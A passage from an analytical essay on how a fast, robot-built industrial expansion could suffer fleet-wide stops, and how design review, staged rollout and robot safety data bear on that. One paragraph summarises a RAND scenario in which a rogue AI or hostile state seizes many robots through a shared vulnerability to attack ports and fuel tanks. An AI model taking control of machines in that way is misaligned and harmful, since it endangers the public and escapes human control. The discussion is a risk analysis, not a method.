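EDF needed about two years, until the end of 2023, to deal with pipes in 16 reactors. So a shared software fault may cause a much shorter stop than a shared fault in metal, if engineers can find the cause and their fix works. The first fix does not always work. Waymo had already restricted freeway driving in April after cars entered construction zones in Phoenix, and had lifted the restriction after making some changes.

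A shared weakness can also attract attackers. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which a hostile state or a rogue AI takes over many robots through one vulnerability and uses them to attack ports and fuel tanks. They expect people would then stop trusting robots, and there might be too few trained humans left to repair the damage. If so, S could be very long, because the machines that do the repairs would be the ones that had stopped. There is no estimate of the scenario's probability.

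### What robots would change

Robots should reduce injuries to workers, if only by replacing them. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues compared American local labour markets and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots lowered injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 workers. That increase is only 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, according to EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024). Places with more exposure to robots also had more deaths from drugs and alcohol, which offset some of the health benefit.

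Studies elsewhere found effects in the same direction. In a Chinese survey, a similar increase lowered a person's probability of injury by 2.25 percentage points, according to VoxDev. The International Federation of Robotics, which represents robot makers, reports in *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?* that European industries that adopted more robots between 2011 and 2019 had 4.3% lower death rates and 3.2% lower injury rates.

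The people who remain may have a harder time. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes a study that found 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones in Amazon warehouses with robots. The increase in minor injuries was sharpest in busy periods such as the winter holidays. Robots can also kill the people who work near them. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes a death caused by a driverless forklift at a water-bottling company in Washington State.

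Most of this evidence concerns simple machines that repeat a fixed task. Robots that plan their own movements may be safer or more dangerous. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) cites several reports of injuries rising after AI-controlled robots arrived.

Reducing worker injuries would probably not prevent many stops. Of the historical fleet-wide stops, only Australia's followed mainly from worker deaths. In wartime America and at the Hawks Nest tunnel, work continued even though many workers died.

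Robots do not make a gas tank, a dam or a chimney less dangerous to people nearby. But a plant staffed by robots doesn't need a town for its workers, so it can be built far from any houses, as most of the wartime ordnance plants were, though someone still has to require builders to do this.

#### Faster inspection

Robots could inspect and repair places that people cannot easily reach. In 2021, EDF used remote-controlled robots to repair eight faulty welds at Flamanville 3, a reactor then under construction in northern France. It could not start until the regulator had approved the method, several weeks later than planned, but it finished all eight that year. Faster machines will not save much time if an official must first approve each new technique.

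AI could shorten the paperwork by reading safety analyses and checking calculations, but it could not make a fault that takes years to develop appear sooner. Inspectors found the French cracks in reactors that had been running for a long time. A review of the drawings would not have found the problem, because engineers did not expect that kind of corrosion in that steel.

The review itself could also suffer a common-cause failure. Review helps because the reviewer might notice what the designer missed. If the same AI system designs and checks the plant, or if separate systems do so but learned from much the same data, the check may miss the same things as the design. A government that replaces human reviewers with the builder's own AI could therefore get a very fast review that catches few of the serious faults.

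### Could review run in parallel?

A government that wants both speed and review could let construction begin before the review ends. Suppose a review takes six months and 5% of plants need a year of extra work. Waiting for the review would delay every plant by six months, while starting at once would cause an average delay of 18 days.

This works for faults that builders can correct afterwards, such as a missing valve or bad wiring, but poorly for the choice of site, because moving a finished tank away from houses means building a new tank. It can also put reviewers under pressure to approve a finished plant, since rejecting it wastes far more money than rejecting a drawing.

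Flamanville 3 gives an idea of how much time and money late corrections can take. About 100 welds on the pipes between the reactor and its turbine needed work. In March 2021 EDF also reported that it had not fully applied its own design standard when it installed three nozzles on the main cooling circuit. It chose to fit a collar around the fault, a part it presumably would not have included in a new reactor. In January 2022 EDF delayed fuel loading from late 2022 to the second quarter of 2023 and raised the estimated cost from €12.4 billion to €12.7 billion. Some of these faults arose during construction, so an earlier design review could not have caught them all.

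### Could review happen once per design?

Reviewing one design and then copying it would suit an automated build-out better than repeated reviews, because the review time does not grow with the number of plants. In the model, five doublings take 10 years if review slows each one and 7.5 years without review. If builders wait two years for a thorough review of one design and then copy it at the unreviewed pace, the doublings take 9.5 years in total, including the wait. If the review happens before the build-out begins, for example while the robots are still under development, it adds little or nothing to the 7.5 years.

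Some checks would still have to happen at each site, because a review of a standard gas tank design can't cover whether a school will stand next to the tank. But the list of checks could be short. The NRC's draft general study for new reactors left only 19 environmental issues to review at each site.

A single review also has to be right, because any fault it misses goes into every copy. Suppose each reviewed design has a 2% chance of containing an undetected fault serious enough to stop every plant that uses it for a year. A country with one design has a 2% chance of losing all its production that year. With ten equally common designs and independent faults, it has an 18% chance of losing at least a tenth. The average loss is the same, but the country with ten designs will almost certainly keep most of its industry running. However, it needs ten reviews and gains less experience with each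 design. Two or three designs for each essential type of plant may be a reasonable compromise.

Frequent changes would undermine this kind of review. The American nuclear industry had little chance to learn from a settled design. Before 1963 the largest plant had a capacity of 300 megawatts. By 1965 the average was 660, and by 1970 it was over 1,000, according to the American Physical Society. Utilities ordered so many plants so quickly that new ones did not benefit from experience with earlier ones.

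Software makes this harder, because a robot factory could receive a new version every week. Perlo and colleagues want compulsory testing and certification for robots controlled by AI, but they warn that current methods do not suit machines that keep learning. A certificate would have to specify which changes need a new review. Waymo made quick repairs by updating thousands of cars at once, but such an update could spread a new fault just as fast.

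Builders could also run a few plants ahead of the rest and watch for problems. Flamanville benefited from an unplanned version of this. A reactor of the same type at Taishan in China had started earlier, and inspectors found worn parts in its fuel assemblies. EDF then planned to supply Flamanville with about sixty reinforced assemblies before startup.

Waiting six months to see how such early plants run before copying them saves time on average only if it removes more than a 50% chance of a year-long fleet-wide stop. Few designs would carry that much risk after a competent review, so a builder who cared only about growth would usually start copying at once. A longer wait makes sense mainly when the plants could kill many people, as a large dam or chemical works could. Until the early plants have run for long enough, builders could site such facilities far from towns, or delay them and copy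 safer ones first.
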